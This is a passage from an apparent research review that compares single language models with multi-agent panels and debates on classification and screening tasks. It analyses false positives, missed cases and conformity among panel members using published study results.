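To find out how much of a panel's advantage comes from additional computation, researchers can give the panel and a single model the same total amount. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) does this for thinking tokens, which a model writes to itself before it answers. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a single model may use all of them, while each member of a four-member panel gets 250.

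The tasks were questions that require several facts in sequence, so the results apply to classification only by analogy. The four models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the debate, two members answered and criticised each other, and another model made the decision. In the group with roles, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic worked in parallel. The next table gives average accuracy in per cent.

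| Thinking tokens | Single model | Debate | Different roles | Best of several answers, chosen by a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 36.3 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 38.1 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 39.8 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 41.7 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 42.3 | 42.0 |

With a budget of 100 tokens, the models hardly reason at all, and groups do better than a single model. From 1,000 tokens upward, the single model does better on average, but its lead over debate shrinks from three points to less than one as the budget grows, leaving the arrangements almost equal. The single model typically uses fewer of its allotted tokens.

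There are some exceptions to the averages. On the harder of the two question sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a budget of 5,000 tokens scored 47.0% in a debate and 41.9% alone. Asking the single model to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, so most of the gap arose because the single model had stopped reasoning too early. The Gemini results are less certain than the others because the budget is only an upper limit and Gemini's reported token use is approximate.

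Tran and Kiela support these results with a theorem from information theory. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything that the single model can read, and $M$ the messages that members of a group write on the basis of $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. Messages derived from the item can't contain more information about the right answer than the item itself. The proof is simple. A single reader with access to $C$ could write the same messages and then apply the group's decision rule to them, so the best possible single reader makes no more errors than the group. The same argument covers false positives, since this reader could reproduce any false-positive rate that the group achieves.

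Real models are not the best possible readers, however, and another member can point out a detail in the item that a model overlooked. The theorem also assumes that members draw only on what the single reader has. Members with different documents bring in new information, and members that run on different base models may too, because those models learned different things in training. The theorem is therefore most relevant to panels in which one base model plays several experts who all read the same item.

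Tran and Kiela tested the first of these exceptions by corrupting the models' input text. When they replaced 30% of its tokens with random ones, the single model still did better than a group whose members worked in sequence, each passing its work to the next. At 70%, the group did clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the group ahead. Because the group's members did not debate, the result shows a benefit of dividing up the work when the text is badly corrupted, but provides little evidence about discussion.

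### The results side by side

In the table, arrows point from the comparison method to the panel. If a study tested several arrangements or tasks, its row shows the one most relevant to false positives.

| Study | Task and sample | Do members discuss? | Compared with | False alarms | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnam and Joshi | Self-harm screening, 161 items | No | Single pass | 7 of 44 → 4 of 42 | Missed cases unchanged |
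| You and Paul | Wrong product categories, 1,000 items | No | Single pass | 20% → 8%, without the graph | Recall 38% → 45% |
| Kula and Tamajka | Claims worth checking, 318 texts | Yes | Single pass | 40% → 25% | Recall 94% → 89% |
| Widyasari and colleagues | Vulnerable code, paired functions | Yes | Single agent | Only as part of the score | Score about doubled |
| Tseng and colleagues | Expert labels, 1,000 items | Yes | Vote among the same models | Not measured | Higher accuracy |
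| Chen and colleagues | Delusional content, 122 diaries | Yes | Vote among the same models | 12 → 11 | Missed cases 5 → 10 |
| Jang and colleagues | Unsupported medical statements, 200 items | In some groups | Single pass | Only as part of F1 | F1 0.415 → 0.497 at best |
| Nori and colleagues | Diagnosis, 304 cases | One model plays all roles | Same model alone | Not applicable | Accuracy 78.6% → 79.9% or 85.5% |
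| *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* | Diagnosis, 16 cases run five times | Yes | The team's first answer | Not applicable | Correct 0 → 61 of 80 |
| Tran and Kiela | Questions requiring several facts | Yes, in the debate | Single model with an equal budget | Not applicable | Accuracy 41.8% → 38.8% at 1,000 tokens |

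## When false positives fall, how many true cases are lost with them?

A panel can produce fewer false positives because it distinguishes true cases from other items better, or because it flags items less readily. The second change also loses true cases, as happened in the debates about delusional content. Precision and accuracy can improve either way, so an improvement in them doesn't show which change happened.

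### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, separates the two. It assumes that every item gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is a true case. True cases give more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap, and the judge flags every item whose evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in units of their spread. (In medicine the same word means recall.) The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages, and a positive value means that the judge is reluctant to flag. If $r$ is recall and $f$ the false-positive rate,

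$$d' = z(r) - z(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(r) + z(f)],$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.9) = 1.28$.

The earlier single pass covered 1,000 items, 100 of them true cases, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20%. Two hypothetical panels each halve the false-positive rate to 10%.

| | False alarms | True cases found | Precision | Accuracy | $d'$ | $c$ |
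|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 180 | 90 | 33% | 81% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Panel A | 90 | 80 | 47% | 89% | 2.12 | +0.22 |
| Panel B | 90 | 90 | 50% | 90% | 2.56 | 0.00 |

Panel A has only raised its threshold, which a single model might do just as well if prompted to be stricter, while Panel B has become better at the task. A study that reported only precision or accuracy would make them look almost equally good.

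The same thing happens with real models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two small models on a test of when to call a software tool. Their balanced accuracy, which averages each model's accuracy on examples that need the tool and examples that don't, was 65% and 64%, but one model rarely called the tool and the other called it on most examples.

Instructions seem to move the criterion more easily than sensitivity. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt and measured how well they refused unsafe requests while answering safe ones. All 13 were more inclined to refuse when the prompt stressed refusal than when it stressed answering, with the average criterion falling from 0.55 to 0.30. Sensitivity changed less, and the direction of the change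 varied between models. The task was not expert labelling, but the result suggests that a simulated expert told to be sceptical may just flag fewer cases.

### A critic that lost more true cases than it cleared false alarms

The US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold records of their internal deliberations, such as recommendations made before a decision. Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, had models look for such material in 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House documents. Human annotators had marked 1,291 of the sentences as privileged. Larooij and Graus consider a missed case, which would release a protected sentence, worse than a false positive, which would black out a sentence the public is entitled to read.

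In one arrangement, a predictor reasoned step by step and labelled each sentence. A critic then looked for flaws in the reasoning and suggested its own label. If the two disagreed, a judge read both and decided. The judge sided with the critic on 1,538 sentences.

| Change to the predictor's label | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flag removed | 611 false alarms cleared | 476 true cases lost |
| Flag added | 129 missed cases recovered | 322 false alarms created |

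About 56% of the removed flags were false alarms. This figure doesn't measure how often the critic's challenges were right, because the counts leave out challenges that the judge rejected. When the added flags in the second row are included, false alarms fell by 289 rather than 611, and the panel found 347 fewer true cases. Larooij and Graus don't say which model the counts come from, but the counts match the reported results for Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, to within a few sentences.

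The critic did better than chance at identifying false alarms. The panel removed 1,087 of the predictor's flags, of which 611 were false alarms. About 46% of the predictor's flags were false alarms, so removing the same number at random would have removed about 498 false alarms. But the panel also removed about half of the predictor's correct flags.

The next table shows how this affected sensitivity ($d'$) and the criterion ($c$). Both values, and the false-positive rates, were calculated from the reported precision and recall.

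| Model and arrangement | False-positive rate | Recall | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain question | 7.6% | 45.8% | 1.33 | 0.77 |
| Qwen, step by step | 25.3% | 74.6% | 1.33 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, step by step with critic and judge | 16.4% | 47.7% | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain question | 26.2% | 80.8% | 1.51 | −0.12 |
| Gemini, step by step | 30.4% | 77.8% | 1.28 | −0.13 |
| Gemini, step by step with critic and judge | 25.3% | 73.8% | 1.30 | 0.01 |

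With Qwen, the panel raised its threshold for flagging and also became worse at distinguishing true cases from other sentences. If the predictor had only raised its threshold until it reached the panel's false-positive rate, its recall would have been about 64%, well above the panel's 48%. That estimate assumes the evidence is equally spread for true cases and other sentences. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found that this assumption failed for all three models tested. Using the unequal spreads measured in that paper, the estimate rises to between 65% and 69%.

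The plain question, asked in one call, achieved nearly as high a recall as the Qwen panel with fewer than half as many false alarms (about 244 against 527). Step-by-step reasoning seems to have greatly improved the model's recall, but it did not change $d'$ and only made the model more likely to flag cases.

Gemini's critic did much less damage. It removed about 165 false positives on balance and lost about 52 true cases, with sensitivity almost unchanged, so this panel resembles the invented Panel A. But asking Gemini the plain question identified more true cases than the panel did, at nearly the same false-positive rate.

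### A critic with a list of known errors

A critic can do better when it is told which mistakes to look for. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label emails from the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that oversees open-source software, and to write a short reason each time. In the emails, people debated whether projects were ready to leave a probationary period. The labels, or codes, recorded the grounds people gave, such as the quality of a project's mentors.

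One of the researchers then read 60 flagged emails for each of six codes. Between 8% and 53% of the emails for each code were false alarms, all of which fell into two types. In a misinterpretation, the label contradicted the code's definition, for instance when an email that only mentioned a mentor was labelled as judging the mentoring. In a meta-discussion, the email's writer debated whether a criterion should count at all, without using it to judge the project. Misinterpretations were by far the more common type for mentoring, while meta-discussions were more common for compliance with Apache's policies.

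For the four codes with the most false alarms, a second call to GPT-4o reviewed every flag. This critic received the email, the code's definition, the original reason and descriptions of the two error types. It was told to veto a flag only if none of the reasons for it held up. Dunivin and colleagues had to state this rule twice because the critic tended to reject a flag as soon as it found any error, and it sometimes still did. The critic also got specific warnings for two codes, such as to be suspicious of authors who say they are mentors without connecting this to the project's condition.

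The reported rates imply these counts for the flags that the researcher had checked:

| Code | False alarms cleared | Correct flags lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural alignment | 12 of 16 | 3 of 44 |
| Mentor engagement | 27 of 32 | 7 of 28 |
| Policy compliance | 7 of 12 | 0 of 48 |
| Technical and market | 21 of 28 | 2 of 32 |
| All four | 67 of 88 | 12 of 152 |

Precision rose from 63% to 87%, but the vetoes also removed 8% of the correct flags. About 85% of the vetoes were right, compared with 56% in the privilege study. This comparison somewhat favors the coding critic, because Dunivin and colleagues had written its instructions after studying errors in these same emails. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

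In a second test on 150 randomly chosen passages, the reported F1 scores rose for all four codes, most of all for "mentor engagement" (0.55 to 0.79) and "technical and market" (0.52 to 0.69). Those two gains are probably overstated, because the reported figures imply that the number of correct flags rose for both codes, which is impossible when the critic can only remove flags. Sampling error could easily explain the discrepancy, since both codes are rare and the calculation combines a flagging rate based on five to seven passages with precision from the earlier check.

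This critic sees only flagged items, so it can't add false alarms, whereas the privilege panel added 322. But it also can't recover cases that the first model missed. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) describes the same limit for language models that check a security scanner's alerts, where the system's recall can never exceed the scanner's. Dunivin and colleagues therefore recommend that the first model flag generously. If the first model may still be missing many cases, they suggest checking a sample of unflagged items and, if necessary, running a second critic that looks for reasons to add the flag.

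### Screening abstracts, where a missed study costs more

A systematic review is an attempt to gather every study on a question. Screeners first read titles and abstracts to decide which studies to read in full. Keeping an irrelevant study wastes some reading time, but a relevant study that they exclude may never be found again.

Screening clearly shows that sensitivity and criterion can change separately. In *LUMEN*, Huang and Lin (2026) had models score 4,314 records on a scale from one to five. Of these records, 38 were relevant.

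| Arrangement | Relevant studies kept | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, keeping scores of 4 and above | 22 of 38 | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, keeping scores of 3 and above | 36 of 38 | 22.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, keeping scores of 3 and above | 36 of 38 | 6.0% |
| Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini, with Claude settling disagreements | 36 of 38 | 24.2% |

The first two rows differ only in the threshold. Claude kept as many relevant studies as Gemini did at the lower threshold, with about a quarter of the false positives, so it was better at distinguishing relevant records from irrelevant ones. Adding two weaker screeners before Claude eliminated that advantage.

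*LLM-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Abstract Screening towards Automated Systematic Reviews* (Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade, 2026) compares discussion with pooling on 66,622 records from 28 medical reviews. Three small models judged whether each record met the review's criteria, and a program ranked the records by the models' answers. The table shows how much reading the ranking saves over a random order if people read from the top until they have found 95% of the relevant studies. Because recall is fixed at 95%, a panel can't improve its result by becoming stricter.

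| Arrangement | Reviews of diagnostic tests | Reviews of treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 53% | 48% |
| Average of the three models' scores | 68% | 61% |
| Average after the models read each other's answers | 58% | 59% |
| A larger model judges the three answers | 55% | 52% |

Averaging without discussion did best, and discussion cost nearly five times as much. Discussion helped the weakest model, Claude 3 Haiku, whose saving on treatment reviews rose from 43% to 60%. But it also made the models' rankings more alike, which left less for averaging to correct. The gap on treatment reviews is small enough to be due to chance, there were only eight diagnostic reviews, and all the models are now old.

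Panels can also raise recall. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) screened more than 2,200 lung cancer trials with five personas, including a permissive clinician and a strict regulator told to prefer missed cases to false alarms. Members who disagreed got follow-up questions and could revise their labels up to three times. With a very cautious DeepSeek model, recall rose from 58% to 93% while precision stayed near 99%, but a human decided the roughly 150 trials on which members remained divided or unsure. With two other models, when a majority vote settled the disputes instead, recall hardly changed (99.1% to 98.8% for one, 94.1% before and after for the other).

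A simpler way to protect recall is to keep any record that at least one screener selects. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same instructions on 1,131 records. Each run found about 82% or 83% of the 316 studies known to be eligible, about the same as the human screeners. The runs disagreed on 94 records, 29 of them eligible. Keeping every record that either run selected would add an average of 47 records to a single run's reading list, 14 or 15 of them eligible, and raise recall to about 87%.

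### When a filter pays

Let $A$ be the number of false alarms that a filter removes, $L$ the number of true cases that it loses, and $C_A$ and $C_M$ the costs of one false alarm and one missed case. The filter saves $A \times C_A$ and costs $L \times C_M$, so, ignoring the expense of running it, it pays if

$$A \times C_A > L \times C_M, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{C_M}{C_A} < \frac{A}{L}.$$

The ratio $A/L$ is the break-even point, so the filter does more harm than good if one missed case is worse than $A/L$ false alarms.

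| Filter | False alarms removed | True cases lost | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented Panel A | 90 | 10 | 9.0 |
| Coding critic, checked flags | 67 | 12 | 5.6 |
| Privilege critic, Gemini | about 165 | about 52 | 3.2 |
| Privilege critic, Qwen, removed flags only | 611 | 476 | 1.3 |
| Privilege critic, Qwen, all changes | 289 | 347 | 0.8 |

If we count only the flags it removed, Qwen's critic is worth using when a missed case is less than 1.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. If we also count the flags it added, it is worth using only when a missed case is less harmful than a false alarm, the opposite of what Larooij and Graus assume. The diary debate lost five true cases and removed one false alarm, so it is worth using only when a missed case is less than a fifth as harmful as a false alarm.

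Under the rule, a single flag should be removed only if the probability that it is correct is below $C_A/(C_A + C_M)$. Doctors face the same trade-off when they decide whom to treat. As *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains, treating everyone with at least a 5% chance of a disease implies that an untreated case is 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. If a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a critic should veto only flags with less than a 9% chance of being correct. By comparison, 44% of the flags removed because of Qwen's critic were correct.

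In *LLM4SCREENLIT*, Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025) suggest counting one missed study as ten false alarms by default in abstract screening, though they want each review team to set its own ratio. At ten to one, none of the filters in the table would be worth using. The ratio can also change which model is best. In one review that they reanalysed, one model missed 125 relevant studies and raised 82 false alarms, while another missed 90 and raised 281. The second model is better only if a missed study counts as more than about 5.7 false alarms. A third model had the highest accuracy, 96%, although it flagged no studies.

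The break-even point also depends on how common true cases are. In the privilege study, 29% of the sentences were true cases. If only 5% were, and the panel's error rates stayed the same, its break-even point would rise from 0.8 to about 6.4, because the panel would have many more false alarms to remove for every true case it might lose. A filter tested on a balanced sample can therefore look much worse than it would in ordinary use, where true cases are often rare.

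A filter that is worth using under this rule may still not be the best choice, because the rule compares it only with leaving the labels unchanged. Without any critic or judge, replacing Qwen's step-by-step predictor with the plain question would have removed about 570 false alarms and lost about 372 true cases, which gives a break-even point of 1.5.

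## Do members change their labels because of arguments or because of other members' labels?

A member may change its label during discussion because a colleague's argument convinced it, because it followed the majority without weighing any argument, or just because it looked at the item again. If everyone sees everyone else's labels and members only follow the majority, discussion removes the dissent and leaves the label that won the blind vote, even if that label is a false alarm. Looking again can overturn a majority, but members can do that without discussion. The case for discussion therefore rests largely on arguments, which in the experiments so far have helped most where members could check them.

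### One round among seven models

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven companies, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Qwen3-max, judge 600 programs written by other models. They labeled each program yes or no for whether it solved its problem correctly, and the correct labels came from running the programs on a full set of tests. The models completed a blind round and then three discussion rounds, in which each member saw the other six verdicts and up to 400 characters of the reasoning behind each, without names and in random order.

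The table covers the 291 programs on which all seven members gave a readable verdict in every round.

| | Blind round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous panels | 39.5% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Verdicts that changed | | 11.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Majority correct | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% |

Almost all the convergence happened the first time members saw each other's verdicts. The number of programs classified correctly rose by two, which could easily be chance. In a slightly larger set of programs, 260 of 270 verdict changes (96.3%) were towards the majority that the member had just seen.

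With only two labels, a member in the minority who changes its label always joins the majority, whatever its reason. The figure therefore shows that dissenters changed their labels and other members rarely did, but not whether the dissenters were conforming or were persuaded by arguments. One member clearly did defer to the majority. It had correctly caught a bug, then withdrew its objection because "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

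### How much a second look explains

To separate the effect of arguments from that of other members' labels, Shu repeated the first discussion round from the same blind verdicts but gave members less to read. These are the results for the 280 programs that were usable in every version.

| What members saw before judging again | Unanimous panels | Share of the full rise |
|---|---|---|
| (Blind round) | 121 (43.2%) | |
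| Nothing new, a second look | 234 (83.6%) | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 219 (78.2%) | 69% |
| Colleagues' real verdicts, no reasons | 251 (89.6%) | 91.5% |
| Real verdicts and reasons | 263 (93.9%) | 100% |

Full discussion made 142 more panels unanimous than the blind round. A second look alone accounts for 113 of these, seeing colleagues' real verdicts for another 17, and reading their reasons for the last 12, a gain of 4.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). Members changed between 10.4% and 11.8% of verdicts in every version, so colleagues had little effect on how many verdicts changed and mostly affected which ones.

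Members who can't see each other probably come to agree because the models share many tendencies, as the correlated errors in Kohli's panel suggest, so separate second readings move their labels in the same direction. The wording of the request also matters. When Hao and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o to answer a set of science questions again, it changed 8.8% of its answers, compared with 16.7% when they explicitly asked it to reconsider. Shu's second look asked for careful re-examination, which implies that something may be wrong.

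The version with random verdicts provides weaker evidence of label-following than it first appears to. In that version, 89.5% of changes went towards the random majority shown. But the program that drew the verdicts gave each one an 82% chance of being "correct", to match the blind round. At that rate, six random verdicts show a majority for "correct" about 92% of the time, a tie about 6% and a majority for "incorrect" about 1%. The figure would therefore be much the same if members generally drifted towards "correct" on a second reading. The random verdicts must still have moved some members, because fewer panels were unanimous after seeing them than after a second look.

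How readily a member changes its verdict depends heavily on the model, and also on how hard the task is. GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts in the real discussion and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%, and the seven models ranked in almost the same order when the verdicts they were shown were random. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested twelve models on nine tasks and found that each gave in to a group most often on the tasks the other models found hardest. The six models that could usually solve the tasks alone gave in 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for the people in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, where a unanimous group gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines. An unsure member has some reason to treat colleagues' labels as evidence, so following them isn't always a mistake, but it gives the panel no information beyond what a vote would provide.

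### The contested items that dropped out

Only 323 of the 600 programs remained after the first discussion round, because Shu dropped a program as soon as any member's answer contained no readable verdict. The dropped programs were far from a random sample.

| | Kept after round 1 | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 323 | 277 |
| Split four to three in the blind round | 3.7% | 31.1% |
| Unanimous in the blind round | 38.7% | 9.0% |
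| Blind majority correct | 92.0% | 70.8% |

The programs that remained after discussion had more agreement to begin with, so comparing them with all 600 programs before discussion would overstate the rise in unanimity by about 13 points. Shu avoids this by following the same programs throughout, but the estimate then describes mostly easy programs. The blind panel had split four to three on 98 programs, and only 12 of these were left after the first round. Ten of the 12 ended up with at most one dissenter. Nobody knows whether the panel would have converged as fast on the other 86, where discussion had the most to correct.

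The flat accuracy is also weaker evidence against deliberation than it seems, because the blind majority had been wrong on only 24 of the 291 programs. One model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. Without it, the panel's unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round, but that check covers only 298 programs, so it recovers few of the contested ones.

### When agreement stops being a warning

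Disagreement can show a user which labels to check. On the full set of 600 programs, the blind majority was right on 65.3% of the 98 four-to-three splits and on 85.5% of the rest. Checking only the splits, a sixth of the programs, would have covered about a third of the panel's errors. After discussion almost no splits remain, so Shu recommends running any outside check on the blind verdicts.

Shu describes the loss more strongly. In the 291 programs, 16 of the blind majority's 24 errors had at least one dissenting verdict, whereas all 22 errors remaining after three rounds of discussion were unanimous. But most of the majority's correct decisions had a dissenter too. The counts imply that the blind majority was wrong on 16 of 176 split programs (9%) and 8 of 115 unanimous ones (7%), so a lone dissent carried little information on these easy items. Unanimous panels were wrong 8% of the time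 after discussion, hardly more than before. The loss is clearer in a smaller test on 141 mathematics problems, where unanimous panels were wrong on 1 of 104 problems before discussion and 7 of 137 after one round.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared deliberation with both a vote and repeated reconsideration. Three copies of a small open model answered questions on general knowledge, moral judgement and safety, then spent three rounds either reading each other's answers or reconsidering alone.

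| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, discussion compared with the blind vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points (may be chance) | +1.2 points |
| Wrong unanimity, discussion compared with second looks | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

With Llama, all three copies agreed on a wrong answer for 11.8% of questions after reconsidering alone and for 19.2% after discussion. When the blind majority was wrong, the Qwen and Llama panels unanimously agreed on the same wrong answer 76% of the time after discussion, compared with 54% and 43% when the copies reconsidered alone. Panels that began split two to one and became unanimous chose the majority's original answer in 73% to 83% of cases. For Qwen and Gemma, that share was about the same whether the panel ended up right or wrong, which suggests that majority support for an answer influenced members more than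 its correctness did.

Batra and colleagues also ran the discussion for twelve rounds. On questions where the three copies had disagreed in the blind round, their final answers were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that reconsidered alone. This mostly reflects unanimity, since members who all give the same answer are right or wrong together. As a rule of thumb, three matching labels after a long discussion are worth about as much as one.

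### What reasons add to labels

Hao and colleagues tracked each member's answers in their test with five copies of GPT-4o. On questions where the copies disagreed, 37% of the answers changed when the copies reconsidered on their own. Of the copies that kept their answers, 29.3% switched to another copy's answer after seeing only what the others had chosen. These switches corrected 349 answers and introduced 295 new errors.

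Another 487 answers stayed the same when the member took a second look and when it saw only its colleagues' answers, but changed when it read their reasons. These changes are the most likely to reflect real persuasion. Only 146 of them went from wrong to right, while 166 went from right to wrong and 175 from one wrong answer to another.

A right answer often has more supporters than a wrong one, so Hao and colleagues also compared members whose answers had equal support. The second column of the table includes only wrong members who had at least one right colleague.

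| What members saw | Right members who adopted a wrong answer | Wrong members who adopted a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 24.4% | 33.1% |
| Answers and reasons | 32.1% | 40.4% |

Members moved towards right answers more readily than towards wrong ones even without seeing any reasons, perhaps because members who are right tend to be surer of their answers. Adding the reasons raised both rates by seven or eight percentage points, so it made GPT-4o more likely to change its answer but no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

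Other models do worse. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that groups made up of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On a broad exam, three copies of Mistral scored 33.6% by a plain vote and 24.4% after discussion, while three copies of GPT-4o-mini stayed at about 82%. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) found that simulated colleagues misled four open models more easily than they corrected them.

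Reasons seem to matter more in an experiment by Batra and colleagues, who separated the reasoning in each message from its final answer line. For Qwen, seeing only another member's answer line multiplied the odds of a member preferring that answer to its own by about 1.8, while seeing only the reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. This may be compatible with Shu's finding that reasons add little, because an explanation usually reveals which answer it supports even without its last line, so the reasoning also works as a label. Shu's members also saw only short excerpts, and Shu measured how often whole panels agreed, which can stay the same even if individual members are influenced more strongly.

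Members' written reasons are poor evidence of why they changed their labels. Batra and colleagues made members answer after reading other members' messages but before writing anything. Among members who later changed their label, this early answer matched the final one in 48.5% to 65.4% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 12.6% to 35.4% when members reconsidered alone. The arguments they had read may still have caused the change, but the explanations they then wrote often justified a choice they had, in effect, already made.

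Stated agreement is also a poor guide to whether members change their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had two or three members discuss 50 opinion questions. Members strongly agreed with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet in every set-up, more than 90% of final choices were the same as the initial ones. This differs from Shu's rapid convergence, perhaps because Qian's questions have no right answer or because Qian's models were newer. When a member does give in, some of its old view may remain. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of models that had yielded to a majority and found that they could still represent the premise behind their original answer. That resembles the gap between private and stated labels in Mansuri and colleagues' withholding model,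 although a represented premise is not necessarily a belief.

### Whether titles persuade

Members of a simulated expert panel can often see each other's professions, so a title could sway them independently of any argument. Batra and colleagues attributed the same message to either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, and described the sender's record on similar questions as strong, poor or unknown. The table shows how much the better description multiplied the odds that a member would prefer the sender's answer to its own.

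| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From member of the public to professor | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| From poor to strong record | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |

Titles had much influence only on Gemma, and records had more influence than titles on all three models. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a colleague without any description. Batra et al. also labelled a colleague's text as the member's own earlier answer, without changing the wording, and this raised the odds of the member siding with it by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. Hiding titles and records would remove some influences unrelated to the item, as Dalkey's anonymous questionnaires did for people.

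### Where arguments overturn a majority

Arguments have worked best on problems where another member can check each step. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and a spy may do either. Three models each assigned every character a role, then discussed the characters one at a time and revised their answers. The share of puzzles the team solved completely rose from 17% to 69% with four characters, and from 3% to 36% with eight.

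These gains are far larger than any classification panel has shown. Some of the improvement may come from going through the puzzle again step by step, since Wu and colleagues had no control in which members took a second look without debating. GPT-5 could also break ties in the final decision, but that can't explain all of the improvement, because individual members improved too, from 35% to 77% on puzzles with four characters.

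Members that started in a wrong majority still usually ended up with the wrong answer. They reached the right one in 34.4% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5 mini and just 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Members that started in a correct majority kept the right answer more than 97% of the time. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, rated how sound the arguments were. Members that followed sound arguments reached the right answer in over 90% of cases, while those that didn't usually reached it in fewer than 55%. DeepSeek-R1 may have rated an argument as sound partly because its conclusion was right, so this link is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would be. It still fits the idea that members must be able to recognise a good argument and that stronger models do this better, which may matter for Shu's judges, many of which were small, cheap models.

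A different design gives each side one advocate, so there is no majority for the judge to follow. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known technologies, and a judge chose between the claims before and after reading the debate.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
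|---|---|---|
| People without expertise | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. People improved after a debate but not after hearing a single adviser, so they seem to have benefited from hearing both sides. GPT-5.2 made about 11 more correct judgements in roughly 200 after a debate. This is the best sign here that exchanged arguments can improve a model's judgement, but Carro and colleagues did not have GPT-5.2 answer twice without a debate, so part of the gain may come from rethinking. The same arguments badly misled the small Gemma model.

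Carro and colleagues then let several judges discuss the debate with each other, so the number of judges on each side could again influence their answers. Some judges had been given a true background belief about the topic and others a false one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed sides 25.1% of the time and judges in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 53.8% and 5.1%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

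Whether minority judges on these panels were right made surprisingly little difference to how often they switched, and if anything they switched more often when they were right. The next table shows the rates.

| Panel | Right minority judges who gave up the right answer | Wrong minority judges who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
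| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

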